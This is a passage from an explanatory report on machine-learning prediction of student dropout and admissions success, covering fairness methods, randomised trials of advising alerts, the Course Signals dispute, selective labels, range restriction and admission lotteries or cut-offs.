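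This is possible because the same record can mean different things in different groups. When Bird and colleagues built a separate model for each race, the weight on earlier college credits was more than twice as large in the model for White students. A predictor that allows for such differences could rank applicants within each group more accurately. A university that wanted a certain number of Black students could then choose those most likely to graduate.

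The gain depends on how much the ranking improves, and in Virginia the ranking hardly improved. The credential model's AUC for Black students was 0.880 whether or not they had a separate model. The gain also depends on how the university selects applicants. If it added race to a predictor like the course model but kept one threshold for everyone, Black applicants' scores would fall and it would admit fewer of them. Separate thresholds by race would avoid this, but the law may not allow them, as a later section explains.

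### Attempts to reduce the gaps

Gándara and colleagues tried four methods of reducing the differences in their random forest. None eliminated them.

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Gives some training records more influence, such as those of Black graduates | Little improvement |
| Disparate impact remover | Changes other inputs so that they reveal less about race | Some improvement, especially for Black students |
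| Exponentiated gradient reduction | Adds a fairness requirement to the training | The largest improvement overall |
| Meta fair classifier | Trains a model to meet chosen fairness measures | Smaller gaps in error rates, but not in the share predicted to graduate |

The first three methods changed accuracy by only a point or two. The meta fair classifier raised it by 10 to 17 points, which is hard to believe. A fairness requirement limits the models the software can choose from, so it would not normally produce such a large gain over four ordinary models. Someone should check that result for leakage before a university relies on it.

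Gándara and Anahideh report that methods applied during training cut the false-alarm rate for Hispanic students from 21% to about 2%. A predictor can achieve this just by flagging far fewer Hispanic students, which might be what a university wants when selecting applicants. But if the university uses the predictions to offer support, many students who are about to drop out could go without a call, so it would also need to know how recall changed.

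A university that buys its predictor usually can't change how it is trained. McConvey and colleagues used 168,550 records from the Ontario college to test six methods that adjust a model's predictions after it has made them. They didn't have access to the college's commercial predictor, so they built a similar model and treated it as one they could not inspect or retrain. They compared groups by age, gender and whether students were Canadian or international, but not by race.

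The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the gaps. Two of them treated smaller groups as disadvantaged, and so helped groups that were already doing well. International students, for example, were the smaller group at this college but had the highest predicted success. McConvey and colleagues call adjustments "fairness theatre" when they improve the figures on a university's dashboard while the errors students experience stay the same or get worse.

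The test data probably included too few students from very small groups to tell whether any of the six methods had helped them. The college's records put non-binary students, those who declined to state their gender and those with missing data into a single category of 154 people. Only about a quarter of them, some 39 students, would have been in the test data.

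## Does flagging students for support help them?

Flagging has helped students in some trials, but a trial with more than 10,000 students at eleven US universities found no overall effect on graduation. Even an accurate predictor helps a student only if the flag reaches someone who can act on it, that person gives the student help she would not otherwise have had, and the help works.

Only some flagged students get new help, and only some of those return because of it. Ruth's university flags 60 of its 200 first-year students. If 30 of them answer the phone and 10 of those already see a tutor, the calls lead to new help for 20. If that help raises a student's chance of returning by 10 percentage points, two more students return, and the return rate goes from 75% to 76%. A trial that randomised all first-year students would need about 29,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting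 that rise, compared with about 3,500 in each group if it randomised only flagged students.

Barshay and Aslanian describe a class at Montgomery County Community College, near Philadelphia, where the flags were accurate but didn't help the students. The system rated four of the 16 students red. Three never came to class, so the professor never met them. She made an extra effort with the fourth, but he stopped attending all his courses partway through the term.

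### Who gains from help?

Knowing who is likely to fail doesn't tell a university whose chances a call would change. In this made-up example, each group has 100 students:

| Risk group | Leave without a call | Leave after a call | Extra students who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Middle | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Low | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Many of the high-risk students may have already decided to leave, or have problems that an adviser can't solve. If the university has time for 100 calls, calling the highest-risk students prevents two from leaving, while calling the middle group prevents ten from leaving. Yet precision is 80% in the high-risk group and 50% in the middle group, so the worse policy would score higher in a standard validation.

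Tim Renick, who led the reforms at Georgia State, aimed them at students in the middle, with averages of B-minus or C-plus. That may have been right for advising, but another kind of help could benefit the highest-risk students most. Past dropout records can't show which students gain most from help, so the university would have to give it to some students at random and compare the gain at each level of risk.

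A risk score also doesn't show what kind of help a student needs. Avery Vining, a Georgia State student with good grades, was about to lose his place over an unpaid bill of $1,400. Tutoring wouldn't have solved this problem. The university paid the bill, and he stayed enrolled.

### The MAAPS trial

The trial at eleven universities tested a programme called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS). *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports its results after six years. The students, who entered in autumn 2016, came from low-income families or were the first in their family to attend college. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a MAAPS adviser. These advisers usually had no more than 150 students each, reviewed their degree plans and contacted them when an alert appeared. The other students had only their university's usual advising.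 Ten universities stopped the programme after three years, and Georgia State continued it for longer.

| | Students | Usual advising | MAAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All universities: graduated | 10,037 | 70% | 70% |
| All universities: graduated or still enrolled | 10,037 | 77% | 76% |
| Georgia State: graduated | 964 | 61% | 68% |
| Georgia State, Black students: graduated | 418 | 55% | 70% |
| Georgia State, other students: graduated | 520 | 68% | 69% |
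| UC Riverside: graduated or still enrolled | 995 | 85% | 80% |

The overall graduation result has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points, so an average gain of more than 2 points is unlikely. As of autumn 2019, the University Innovation Alliance's *Proactive Advising* had reported positive results at five campuses, three of them statistically significant, but after six years only Georgia State had a significant gain.

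Georgia State's 7 points could be anything from about 1 to 13. Even if MAAPS had no effect anywhere, there would be roughly an 18% chance of a graduation result this strong, in either direction, at one or more of the eleven universities. But Georgia State designed the programme, ran it for longest and already had a central advising office, so it was the most likely place for a real effect. The negative result at UC Riverside is weaker evidence because graduation rates there hardly differed. It came mostly from the number of students still enrolled without a degree, which was 38 in the control group and 20 in the MAAPS group.

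Rossman and colleagues suggest that Black students at Georgia State gained more partly because they received more help. Over four years, these students averaged 23.3 contacts with advisers, compared with 21.2 for other students. Two extra contacts seem unlikely to explain much of the difference between a 15-point gain and a 1-point gain.

Even the Georgia State result is weak evidence that the predictor helps students. The university had been tracking all its students since 2012, so the control group's advisers probably had alerts too. If so, the trial measured the effect of more intensive advising when both groups' advisers had alerts, and the alerts themselves might have added nothing.

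Most of the other universities struggled to deliver the programme. A few had no working alert system for the first half of the programme. At eight universities, students kept their departmental adviser, and many preferred to see that adviser instead. At four, between a third and a half of the MAAPS students had not met their MAAPS adviser in person by the end of the second year. The null result may therefore underestimate what the programme could do if fully delivered, but a university thinking of copying it should expect similar problems.

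*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines what Georgia State's MAAPS advisers contributed. The five advisers logged 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 kinds of action they took, such as correcting a student's schedule or recommending career counselling. The researchers tested whether each kind of action was related to later grades or persistence among students with similar records. If it was, advisers may have chosen it using something the records lacked, such as knowledge of a family problem. Five kinds of action showed such a relationship, and the researchers estimate that about two-thirds of all actions were plausibly targeted in this way. They acknowledge that the test can't prove this. An action that helped everyone equally would show the same relationship even if the advisers had chosen students at random. The advisers' notes support the idea,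 however, because they often mention money troubles and personal circumstances.

Georgia State is famous for a much larger figure than 7 points, the 23-point rise in its graduation rate that Renick described to Barshay and Aslanian. But *Practitioner Perspectives on the Use of Predictive Analytics in Targeted Advising* (Klempin, Grant and Ramos, 2018) notes that the university hired 42 advisers when it launched the system, cutting the load from more than 700 students per adviser to 300. The university also gave out more than 13,000 small grants in six years. The overall rise therefore doesn't show how much the predictor contributed.

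### Smaller trials

Coaching can help students stay enrolled. Ithaka S+R's *Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS)* cites earlier programmes that raised retention by 9 to 14 percent, which is why the participating universities expected MAAPS to succeed.

The Open University ran a trial closer to what Ruth's university does. *How Can Predictive Learning Analytics and Motivational Interventions Increase Student Retention* (Herodotou, Naydenova and colleagues, 2020) describes 630 students whose predicted chance of completing was low, 318 of whom were randomly chosen for extra contact by text, phone and e-mail. The contacted students were significantly more likely to stay than the others. This is good evidence that contacting flagged students can help, but probably not good evidence of how much it helps. If about half the students stayed, a trial of this size would find a significant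 difference only if the observed gap was about 8 percentage points or more, so small trials that find a significant difference tend to exaggerate small effects.

Two other British trials compared different ways of responding to a flag. TASO, a centre that evaluates efforts to improve student outcomes, commissioned them because there was almost no causal evidence from the UK, according to its report *Using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions* (2024). First-year students at Nottingham Trent University triggered an alert if they left no trace in the university's systems for ten days. Some then got a phone call, while others got an e-mail inviting them to request one. TASO found no measurable difference in later engagement between the groups there or in a similar trial at Sheffield Hallam University. Because every group was contacted, the trials can't show whether alerts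 help, but they suggest that a university could save its advisers some time by sending an e-mail first.

Mid-term warning e-mails may have a small effect on grades. In a randomised trial in a statistics course, Rotondi and colleagues found a median final grade of 74.6 with the e-mails and 72.4 without.

The larger reported effects tend to come from studies with weaker designs. The Open University's *Using predictive learning analytics to improve student retention* credits its tools with cutting first-year dropout at a Prague engineering faculty from 37% to 19%. The study had no randomised control group, so changes in the intake, the teaching or the exams could account for some of that fall.

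### The dispute over Course Signals

Purdue University's Course Signals showed students a green, yellow or red light for each course. In EDUCAUSE Review in 2012, three Purdue researchers reported that four-year retention was 69% among students who had never taken a Signals course, 87% among those who had taken one and 93% among those who had taken two or more. Purdue later claimed that taking two Signals courses raised the six-year graduation rate by 21%.

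Mike Caulfield, who worked on digital learning at Washington State University, suspected that staying enrolled led students to take Signals courses, rather than the reverse. Students who stay longer take more courses, so they have more chances to take one that uses Signals. Suppose 1,000 students enter and 200 leave after the first term. Each term, a random half of those enrolled take one Signals course, which has no effect on whether they stay.

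| Signals courses in first year | Left | Stayed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 67% |
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 80% |
| 2 | 0 | 200 | 100% |

Students who left after one term could not have used the useless system twice, so it appears to keep everyone who did. Alfred Essa of McGraw-Hill Education made the same point with a full simulation in which students received chocolates instead of Signals courses. The chocolates also appeared to improve retention (Straumsheim, 2013, *Student retention software comes under microscope*).

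Purdue's own data fitted this explanation. In the cohort described in EDUCAUSE Review, first-year retention was 13 points higher for students with one Signals course than for those with none. Caulfield (2012), in *Course Signals and Analytics*, noticed that for the 2009 entrants, taking at least one Signals course was associated with a retention gain of only 1.3%. By then Signals had spread to many more courses, so even students who left early had often taken one.

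Matt Pistilli, one of the Purdue researchers, defended the claims as a straightforward analysis of retention rates but said more research was needed. But comparing the rates directly creates a false effect. e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears Meaningless* proposed counting only students who had finished their first year. In the example above, all 800 of them return, however many Signals courses they took, and the effect disappears.

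The criticism doesn't affect Purdue's evidence on grades. In one statistics course, the share of students with a D or F fell from 31% to 14% after the professor adopted Signals. This compares two terms, so the drop could reflect different students or easier marking. In *What the Course Signals "Kerfuffle" is About* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2013), Caulfield accepts that grades improved and expects some effect on retention, but well below 21%. Caulfield also suggests that students may have worked harder in Signals courses at the expense of their other courses.

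### Are individual scores necessary?

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicted whether pupils aged roughly 10 to 14 would finish high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated it on about 215,000 pupils in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The system ranked pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 3% of the pupils it labelled low-risk failed to graduate on time, compared with just over 30% of those it labelled high-risk.

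The researchers tested whether the high-risk label helped by comparing pupils just above and just below its cut-off, an estimated risk of about 24.5%. Pupils just below the cut-off were labelled moderate-risk, though they were almost identical to those just above it. Any jump in graduation at that point should therefore come from the label and whatever schools did about it. On-time graduation was 4.8 percentage points higher just above the cut-off, with an interval from −2 to 11.6. The label may have helped, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

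If flagging pupils did not help them, it would be hard to find out why. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what help pupils received.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and average test scores. Among the 11% of pupils the full model rated riskiest, 39% did not graduate on time, compared with 32% for the school-based model. Since about 10% of all pupils failed to graduate on time, the full model would flag about 43 of every 100 such pupils and the school-based model about 35.

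Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't matter for targeting help. If help adds 5 points to anyone's chance of graduating, it produces as many extra graduates in one group as in the other. The argument assumes that help works equally well for everyone, but it may work better or worse for pupils at higher risk. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that pupils chosen according to their school could gain more, since they have better attendance and test scores. School-based targeting also allows help that can't be directed using individual scores, such as smaller classes. Its main drawback is that it overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools.

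The result depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to places such as New York City. Students at one university share most of their environment, so the nearest equivalent would be to target courses or degree programmes. Montgomery, whose experiment with individual flags failed, has moved in that direction and reports more success with services for larger groups, including free online tutoring and an orientation programme for online students.

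### Possible harms

The most common worry is that students who learn they are predicted to fail may become discouraged and stop trying. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former pupil objects that the system labels children before giving them a chance, though she was reacting to the idea rather than describing a label's effect on her. The Wisconsin comparison makes a large harm near the cut-off unlikely, since the interval goes no lower than −2 points. But school staff saw that label, and telling students might have a different effect. Strayer University, an online for-profit institution, keeps predicted results even from its instructors, in case they give up on students with low chances.

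Staff also have doubts about predictive tools. Klempin and colleagues interviewed 58 people at nine colleges and found that advisers and others who had to use the tools were more critical than administrators. People at the three colleges already using the tools had more concerns than people at colleges still planning to, but with only three colleges in that group, this difference may reflect those particular colleges.

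Steering students towards easier subjects is harder to rule out. Rossman and colleagues found no evidence of it at Georgia State, where 16% of Black students in the trial were taking a science, technology, engineering or mathematics major in 2020, the same share as other students. But advisers could have steered both groups equally. A better test would compare students who had MAAPS advisers with those who didn't, and would look at individual majors, because a broad category can hide a move like Keenan Robinson's from nursing to respiratory therapy. Barshay and Aslanian report that Black students are slightly underrepresented in nursing at Georgia State and slightly overrepresented in respiratory therapy. That pattern is consistent with steering, but it could have existed before the predictor was introduced.

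Surveillance affects every student, including those the predictor never flags. Nottingham Trent's system records building access and library loans, according to TASO's *Learning analytics Randomised controlled trials (Nottingham Trent University)* (2023). In an informal poll by Georgia State's student newspaper, most students didn't know that the university was tracking their risk of dropping out. Some found the tracking useful, and others thought it invaded their privacy.

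*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) goes further and argues that dropout prediction reproduces injustice however accurate it is, because it treats the "dropout" as the problem. Better validation can't answer that objection. This is another reason to run a trial, since a university could at least weigh evidence that flagging helps students against the objection. Students also have to trust that the university will use the scores only to help them. The president of Mount St. Mary's University allegedly planned to use such data to push students out, as a later section describes.

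### When help works, the predictor looks worse

Perdomo and colleagues write that a high-risk label ought to be a "self-negating prophecy". But when a call persuades a flagged student to stay, that student looks like a false alarm in the records. This is why successful calls lowered the measured precision at Ruth's university in the earlier example.

If a student leaves because the flag discouraged her, her departure counts as a correct prediction. A system that drives students away can therefore appear more accurate than one that helps them stay, since a flagged student who stays counts as an error.

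Wisconsin's risk scores were badly calibrated. White pupils with an estimated risk of about 65% failed to graduate on time only 20% of the time. Successful help can't plausibly account for most of that 45-point gap, because the label's estimated effect was about 5 points.

The random check suggested earlier, which leaves some flagged students uncalled, can separate the two explanations. Suppose Ruth's university has time to call only 40 of the 60 flagged students. If 10 of the 20 uncalled students leave, the predictor's precision without help is still about 50%. If 13 of the 40 called students leave, or 33%, the calls appear to have cut the departure rate by about 17 percentage points. To estimate recall, the analyst counts each uncalled student three times, because the 20 represent all 60. By that estimate, 30 flagged students would have left without calls. The predictor missed another 20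 who left, so recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%, the same as before the calls began.

With only 20 uncalled students, the precision could be from 30% to 70%, so the university would need to combine several years of results. A few of those 20 might also have stayed if someone had phoned them. Not calling them is easier to justify when there isn't time to call everyone, because some students will go without a call anyway.

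## Can a predictor tested on enrolled students be trusted on applicants?

A predictor tested on enrolled students can't be trusted on applicants without further evidence. If a university leaves some students flagged as at risk uncalled, it can still see which of them drop out, but it never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done. A test on enrolled students can therefore make a predictor look accurate about weak applicants when it is far too optimistic about them. It can also understate how well the predictor ranks applicants.

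### Selective labels

Suppose 400 people apply to a university. The admissions officers can judge motivation from letters and interviews, but the model uses only grades. The officers admit everyone except the applicants with both low grades and weak motivation, and everyone they admit enrols.

| Grades | Motivation | Applicants | Chance of success | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 100 | 90% | Yes |
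| High | Weak | 100 | 60% | Yes |
| Low | Strong | 100 | 60% | Yes |
| Low | Weak | 100 | 30% | No |

Of the 100 low-grade students who enrol, 60 succeed, so a model trained on the university's records gives every low-grade applicant a 60% chance of success. But only 90 of the 200 low-grade applicants (45%) would succeed. Among the 100 whom the officers rejected, 30% would.

Held-out data won't reveal the mistake, because every low-grade student in the test set also has strong motivation. The model predicts that 60% of these students will succeed, and 60% do, so its calibration looks perfect. If the university then replaced its admissions officers with the model and admitted everyone with a predicted chance of success above 50%, it would admit all 400 applicants, and 70 of the 100 extra students would fail.

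Testing on enrolled students, however, understates how well the model ranks applicants. Among enrolled students, 75% of those with high grades and 60% of those with low grades succeed, a gap of 15 percentage points, compared with 30 points among all applicants. The AUC is 0.58 for enrolled students and 0.66 for applicants. The gap is smaller among enrolled students because those with low grades needed strong motivation to get in.

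This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are known only for people whom an earlier decision let through. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose for further testing. In lending, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research showing that tests on approved borrowers systematically misrepresent a credit model's accuracy and fairness across all loan applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure disparities between groups only among the people accepted.

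Recording motivation would improve the model, but the university would still have no outcomes for applicants with both low grades and weak motivation. An analyst could assume that each weakness lowers the chance of success by 30 points, which gives these applicants a 30% chance. A logistic regression would instead divide the odds by the same number for each weakness. One weakness lowers the odds from 9 to 1 (90%) to 1.5 to 1 (60%), a division by six, so a second would lower them to 0.25 to 1, or 20%. Both models fit the enrolled students perfectly, and the university has no records that would show which is right.

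*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, such data can't determine a model's average error in the whole population. It fills in the missing outcomes by extrapolation, as in the two calculations above. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard adjustments for unrepresentative samples often fail here even if the model has all the relevant information. One such adjustment gives more weight to people from under-represented groups, which can't help a group with nobody in the data.

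Differences between admissions officers can help estimate how rejected applicants would have done. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one decision-maker may accept a person whom another would have rejected. If applications are assigned to strict and lenient officers more or less at random, the results of students admitted by lenient officers show how some of the applicants rejected by strict officers would have done. The method provides no direct evidence about applicants whom every officer would reject.

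### Range restriction

A predictor can also look weak because the students in the test are too similar, a problem called range restriction. If a university admits only applicants with excellent grades, the differences in grades among its students are small compared with differences in health, money and everything else that affects success. The correlation between grades and success will then be low, even if grades matter a great deal across the whole applicant pool.

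The usual correction, which Thorndike set out in 1949, estimates the correlation among applicants from the one among enrolled students. In the notation used here, the formula in Quantargo's *range.correction* is

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation among enrolled students and u is the spread (standard deviation) of the predictor among applicants divided by its spread among enrolled students. If r is 0.25 and applicants' scores are 1.8 times as spread out, r' is 0.45 / √1.14, or about 0.42. The predictor accounts for 6% of the variation in outcomes among enrolled students but 18% among applicants.

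The formula follows from treating outcomes as a straight line plus scatter. The ratio of explained to unexplained variation is r² / (1 − r²). Making the scores u times as spread out multiplies the explained variation by u² and leaves the scatter alone, so

r'² / (1 − r'²) = u² × r² / (1 − r²)

and solving for r' gives Thorndike's correction.

This derivation assumes the same straight line and the same amount of scatter across the whole range of applicants. If success hardly changes with grades below the level the university admits, the correction will overstate how useful grades are. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) warns that selection can magnify concerns about both assumptions.

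The formula also assumes that the university selected on the predictor alone. Le and Schmidt (2006) write that this is rare and that real selection is almost always indirect, meaning that it depends on something else related to the predictor. Among all 400 applicants, the correlation between having high grades and succeeding is 0.31, but among enrolled students it is 0.15. Grades are only 1.06 times as spread out among applicants as among enrolled students, so the formula raises the correlation to just 0.16. The correction is too small because the officers also selected on motivation, which the formula doesn't take into account.

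Selection of this kind can even reverse the relationship between a predictor and an outcome. One study at four flagship state universities found that men who left doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics had higher average scores on the quantitative GRE than men who finished, 742 against 723. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* objects that almost nobody at those universities had a low score, so the result doesn't show how low scorers would do. That is a fair objection to dropping the test on this evidence, but it doesn't show that low scorers would fail, and a university that wants to reject them needs evidence that they would.

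### The dispute over physics doctorates

*Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups* (Miller, Zwickl and colleagues, 2019) analysed 3,962 students who entered 24 US doctoral programmes between 2000 and 2010. The study used separate logistic regressions to predict completion for all students, US students, US men and US women. Undergraduate grades were a significant predictor in all four models and the quantitative GRE in two. The physics and verbal GRE tests were not significant in any. Among US students, those at the 90th percentile of the physics test were only 7% more likely to finish than those at the 10th.

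Miller and colleagues conclude that the scores predict completion less well than admissions committees assume. They also show that a strict minimum disproportionately excludes women and Black test takers. About a quarter of programmes publish a minimum physics score of around 700. Women made up 20% of US test takers but 11% of those scoring above 700, and Black test takers made up 1.8% of the total but 0.6% of those above 700.

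Weissman's comment *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019, final version 2020) raised several statistical objections. The most important is that the models include each programme's rank. Students get into a highly ranked programme through high scores or through other strengths, such as research experience. Among students at equally ranked programmes, those with lower scores will therefore tend to have more of the other strengths, just as the low-grade students in the example all had strong motivation. Comparing these students makes the scores look less useful than they are, a problem known as collider bias.

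Weissman also objected to range restriction, to the use of overlapping tests in the same model, and to blurring the difference between failing to find an effect and showing that there is none.

*Response to comment on "Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access"* (Miller, Zwickl and colleagues, 2020) defended including programme rank in the analysis. Highly ranked programmes may fund and mentor students differently, so leaving rank out could attribute the programmes' effects to the GRE. This is a real difficulty, because students at the top programmes in the original study had about twice the odds of finishing.

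Leaving rank out of the model, as a check for collider bias, hardly changed the effect of the physics test. But the model without rank measured each score relative to the average in the student's own programme, so it still compared students within programmes. Weissman objected to that comparison, and the check therefore can't rule out collider bias.

The new model's result for the physics test is also less negative than "not significant" suggests. The estimated odds of finishing were 26% higher for a student who scored 40 percentile points above another in the same programme. The 95% interval runs from 1% lower to 61% higher, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a substantial one.

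Miller and colleagues are largely right about range restriction on the physics test if the comparison group is everyone who took the GRE intending to study physics. The middle half of that group spans 49 percentile points, compared with 43 among the enrolled students. For the quantitative test, they describe the enrolled students' range as about two-thirds of the full range, but their table gives 10 points against 22, which is less than half. The range within a single programme is probably narrower still. Range restriction doesn't by itself bias the slope in a regression, but it makes the estimate less certain.

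The overlap between the tests is a weaker objection. The physics and quantitative scores have a correlation of 0.55, and by the reply's figures, this and the other overlaps make the physics estimate at most about 1.4 times as uncertain as it would be without them. In the reply's model comparison for all students, three GRE scores and grades together fit clearly better than grades alone, even after a penalty for the extra inputs, but for US women the model with grades alone does best.

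How well a predictor works also depends on the outcome it predicts. *Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA* (2021), a follow-up to the physics study, notes that GRE scores consistently predict graduate grades better than completion.

The physics data support a modest link between scores and completion among admitted students. They are too weak to show that the tests "fail to predict" completion among applicants, or to justify a minimum score of 700.

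### Admission by lottery

A university that admits applicants at random learns how those its usual procedure would reject perform as students. Dutch medical schools came close to this. From 2000, according to *Lessons learned from 15 years of non‐grades‐based selection for medical school*, they filled some places through their own selection procedures and others through a national lottery that gave better odds to applicants with higher grades. Applicants whom a school had rejected could still win a place through the lottery, which the Netherlands abolished from the 2017–18 academic year.

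In *Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students*, Vos, Wouters and colleagues (2019) followed students who entered a school in Amsterdam between 2006 and 2009. The school first scored applicants' activities and motivation, then gave academic tests to those who passed.

| Route into the school | Students | Degree in three years | Degree in four years | Dropped out |
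|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 416 | 64.2% | 81.5% | 7.5% |
| Rejected at the first step, then lottery | 169 | 57.4% | 80.5% | 8.3% |
| Rejected at the second step, then lottery | 57 | 50.9% | 78.9% | 3.5% |
| Withdrew from selection, then lottery | 42 | 42.9% | 71.4% | 16.7% |
| Lottery only | 366 | 51.6% | 74.3% | 9.3% |

Vos and colleagues found no significant difference between selected students and either group of rejected ones, but one of those groups had only 57 students, so the study could easily have missed a difference. The two rejected groups combined had a three-year completion rate of 56%, 8 points below the selected students, with an interval of roughly 0 to 16 points. After four years the gap was about 1 point, and dropout was practically the same. The procedure may have identified students who would finish on time, but there is no sign that it predicted who would eventually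 finish.

Selected students did significantly better than those who had entered only the lottery. Vos and colleagues suggest that a demanding procedure discourages applicants at risk of delay, so having the procedure mattered more than which applicants it selected. *Selection into medicine*, a study at Maastricht, left out lottery-only students and compared selected applicants with a group made up mainly of rejected ones, which is a better test of the selection decisions.

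Results elsewhere were mixed. *Non-cognitive selected students do not outperform lottery-admitted students* describes earlier research at the medical school it studied, where students who passed both a non-academic and an academic selection step dropped out less often than students admitted by lottery. The review *Selection and lottery in medical school admissions* calls the evidence inconclusive and notes that the differences seem to have shrunk over the years.

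Past grades can still be useful for prediction. Applicants with top school grades bypassed both routes, and Vos and colleagues report that such students consistently outperformed the others in earlier studies. The lottery comparisons test what portfolios, interviews and extra exams add to grades. A university could test a machine-learning predictor in the same way, by scoring all lottery entrants before they start and comparing the scores with their later results.

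### Natural experiments at cut-offs

Admission cut-offs allow the same kind of comparison as Wisconsin's high-risk threshold, in this case to show how an offer affects applicants at the margin. *College Admission as a Screening and Sorting Device* (Gandil and Leuven, 2022) uses this method on data from about 245,000 people who applied to Danish higher education between 2010 and 2015. Danish programmes fill some places by school grades alone (quota 1) and others by ranking applicants on other criteria, such as essays, CVs, tests or interviews (quota 2).

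The study gives direct evidence that tests on enrolled students can understate a predictor's strength. Among everyone admitted through quota 1, a student ten percentile places higher in the grade ranking was 1.0 percentage point more likely to complete the programme. Among those whose admission depended on the cut-off, the difference was 3.4 points. For quota 2, testing on enrolled students overstated the predictor's strength. The programmes' own rankings predicted completion well among all admitted students, but Gandil and Leuven found no reliable relationship among those whose admission depended on the cut-off.

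In the made-up example of 400 applicants, the correlation between grades and motivation falls from 0 among applicants to −0.5 among students. The Danish data show the same pattern. Among people who applied through both quotas, the correlation between the grade ranking and the quota 2 ranking was 0.49. Among those who cleared at least one cut-off, it was −0.01, because people with a low rank on one list needed a high rank on the other to clear a cut-off.

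Among marginal applicants, 52% of those admitted through quota 2 completed their programme, compared with 50% of those admitted on grades. Gandil and Leuven found that this difference came entirely from who applied. With the same pool of applicants, the programmes' quota 2 rankings did no better than grades.

Admission cut-offs also make it possible to measure how rejection affects applicants, which no test on enrolled students can do. An offer through quota 2 raised a marginal applicant's chance of completing any degree by about 7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for quota 1. About 80% of each group completed some degree if admitted, so most would have completed one elsewhere if rejected.

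The method describes only people near a cut-off, so it can help a university decide whether to admit slightly more or slightly fewer people, but not whether to admit applicants far below the cut-off.

Gandil and Leuven describe a study by Grosz of nursing programmes at California community colleges that replaced lotteries and waiting lists with selection by grades. Incoming students' average grades rose, but Grosz found no evidence that completion or exam results improved, although the estimates were imprecise.

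A system that admits everyone with a school diploma avoids selective labels almost completely. *Enrollment and Degree Completion in Higher Education Without Admission Standards* studies such a system, in which fewer than half of students passed all their first-year courses. Its model suggests that moderate admission thresholds would raise degree completion. This result is simulated, but the data behind it include the outcomes of weak students, which a selective university doesn't have.

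### Admitting a random few

A selective university can create the missing data. In the example, suppose it admits 20 of the 100 rejected applicants at random. About 6 of them would succeed. Counting each of the 20 five times, by the same reasoning as for the uncalled students, gives the correct success rate among low-grade applicants, (60 + 5 × 6) / 200, or 45%. With only 20 students, the interval for the rejected group's success rate runs from 15% to 52%, but it still rules out the model's 60%.

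However, about 14 of the 20 would fail, perhaps with debts, and they might take places from applicants with better chances. A less harmful version is to fill the last few places by lottery among applicants close to the cut-off. This hardly lowers the expected success rate, but it provides no information about applicants further down.

Weissman proposed a randomised trial of GRE-based admissions. Miller and colleagues replied that relying on programmes that volunteered would bias the trial, and that people and time would be better spent on the known reasons students leave, such as conflicts with mentors. Each programme would still learn about its own applicants, even though the programmes that volunteered might well be unusual.

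A university can also test a predictor by checking which of its already admitted students the predictor would have rejected. Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* for a further 10% cut in admissions in Denmark. The outcomes are all known, provided that the cut would not have changed how students switch between programmes. This test can show whom to reject if the university admits fewer students, but not which rejected applicants should be admitted in their place.

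### How applicants respond to a score

Even a predictor that passes one of these tests may stop working once applicants know that the university uses it to select students. Suppose half of applicants are strongly motivated and half are weakly motivated, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second take an optional summer course. An applicant who took the course then has an 80% chance of being strongly motivated. If the university starts rewarding the course, take-up might rise to 100% in the first group and 60% in the second. The chance would then fall to 63%, but the predictor would still give the course its old weight.

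Inputs that applicants can easily change are the most likely to become less reliable once they are used for selection. Nielsen and colleagues got their best predictions by including which programmes people had applied to and in what order, but applicants could rearrange those lists once the lists affected admission.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what happens when a predictor changes people's behaviour and the institution sees outcomes only for those it accepts. In one of its examples, a range of models accept only people who succeed. The institution would then have no failures in its records and could not use them to tell how the people it rejected would have done.

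If admission depends on achievement, pupils might study harder at school, which would be a point in favour of selection. Bleemer and Rothstein (2026), in *The Meritocratic Consensus and Stratification in Higher Education*, consider this argument plausible but find little or no empirical evidence for it.

A selection method can also change the pool of applicants. In the Danish data, entry tests raised programme completion among marginal applicants by 12 percentage points, and Gandil and Leuven attribute the gain to self-selection by applicants willing to sit the tests. A machine-learning predictor that scores existing school records requires no effort from applicants, so a university that replaced the tests with it would lose this self-selection. Comparing how the tests and the predictor rank the same people would not show the loss.

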